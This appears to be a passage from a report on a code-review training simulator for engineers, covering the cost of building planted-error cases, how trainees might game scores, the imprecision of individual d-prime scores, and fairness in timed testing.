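Suppose the team wants 240 cases, half of them faulty. If an engineer needs an hour to plant and document each error, the faulty cases will take 120 hours. Two experts who each spend half an hour on every case will need another 240 hours. With 100 hours to inspect the sample of accepted changes and 20 to settle disagreements, the total is 480 hours, or 12 weeks of one engineer's time. Replacing a quarter of the cases each year will take about 95 more hours per year.

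If a senior engineer spent 20 hours supervising each trainee's real reviews, the simulator would take as much expert time as supervising 24 trainees. This company would recover that time in its second year if trainees learned equally well from simulation. The comparison leaves out the software, the time needed to try out the cases, and the faults that supervisors catch in live code while teaching.

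A company with three recruits a year would take much longer to recover the cost. It could share a collection of cases with other companies, but the code in them would be less like its own and the answers would be more likely to leak.

### Gaming and the use of scores

Trainees can raise their scores without learning to review. They can share answers, secretly use an AI tool in an unaided test, or notice that planted errors usually sit in very small edits. Fresh test cases and naturally occurring errors make this harder. Requiring trainees to locate each error and explain why it is wrong prevents them from getting credit for lucky guesses. Scoring that penalises only missed errors gives trainees a reason to object to everything, while penalising only false alarms gives them a reason to approve everything.

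These problems become worse when scores affect pay or promotion. A trainee's score is also much less precise than a group average. With 20 faulty and 20 sound changes, the standard error of d′ for someone who catches half of the errors is about 0.55. Two equally skilled trainees would differ by more than half a point about half of the time, so ranking trainees of similar skill by score would mostly reward luck. Someone whose skill exactly matches a pass mark would also fail about half of the time.

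The test may also measure things that have little to do with review skill. A strict time limit could penalise people who read English slowly or use a screen reader, even if they would find the same faults in an ordinary working day. Somebody who has already worked on the payment code would have an advantage over somebody from another department. The team should compare results with and without the time limit, and give trainees a chance to learn the code before the test.

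The company should probably let only the trainee and the trainer see practice scores, so that people don't hide their mistakes. If it also needs to decide who can approve payment changes alone, it should use a separate test, repeat it for anyone near the pass mark, and let people challenge the answers. Those who fail would get more practice and keep working with a second reviewer.
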